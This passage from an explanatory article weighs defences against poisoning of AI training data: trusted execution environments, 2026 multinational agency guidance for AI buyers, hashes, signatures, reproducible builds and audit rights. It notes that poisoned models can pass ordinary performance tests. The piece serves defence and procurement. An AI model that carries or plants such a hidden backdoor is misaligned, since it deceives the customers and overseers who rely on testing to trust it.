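The remaining possibility is to train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying the program and its inputs. If the imagined company had trained its model entirely inside one, the attacker would have found it much harder to add documents unnoticed, and the statement might have listed them. The customer would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody would have to compare the listed inputs with the ones the company intended. Cesarano and Monperrus write that neither secure hardware nor statistical checking yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

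### What the cybersecurity agencies tell buyers

In March 2026, agencies from eight countries issued joint guidance for organisations that buy or build AI systems, published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It divides the supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and outside services, and suggests questions to ask vendors about each. One question is how the vendor ensures nobody has maliciously modified its model. The imagined company could answer by truthfully describing its signatures and records, but that would make the customer no safer.

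Under the guidance, organisations should require bills of materials for software and AI, and ensure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. It also suggests contract terms, including limits on using the customer's data for training, the right to audit the supplier, and guarantees that the service will continue. The March revision added advice on quarantining outside data and testing model performance, according to a list of changes also titled *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

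The agencies write that hashes and signatures check data only against its source and do "not include any modifications made to the data prior to publishing". They refer readers to the same passage for models. Records that follow a dataset through every change since its creation would be more robust, but the agencies say these are still in development.

Some of their other advice is weaker. They say performance testing can reveal poisoning, but the poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiments scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which the developer releases the model's components and build instructions, and the user builds the model and checks its hash. That can work for compression if the instructions include the details Liu and Tsai had to supply. For training, it would work only with a method like Open-1B's, and the user would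 have to pay for the whole run.

Incident reports and audit rights are the most useful of these demands for a customer of the imagined company. The customer would probably learn of the break-in only if the company discovered and disclosed it. Audit rights would let the customer hire someone to replay part of the training under a confidentiality agreement. A large bank might get such terms from a supplier, but people who download a free model have no contract that could include them.
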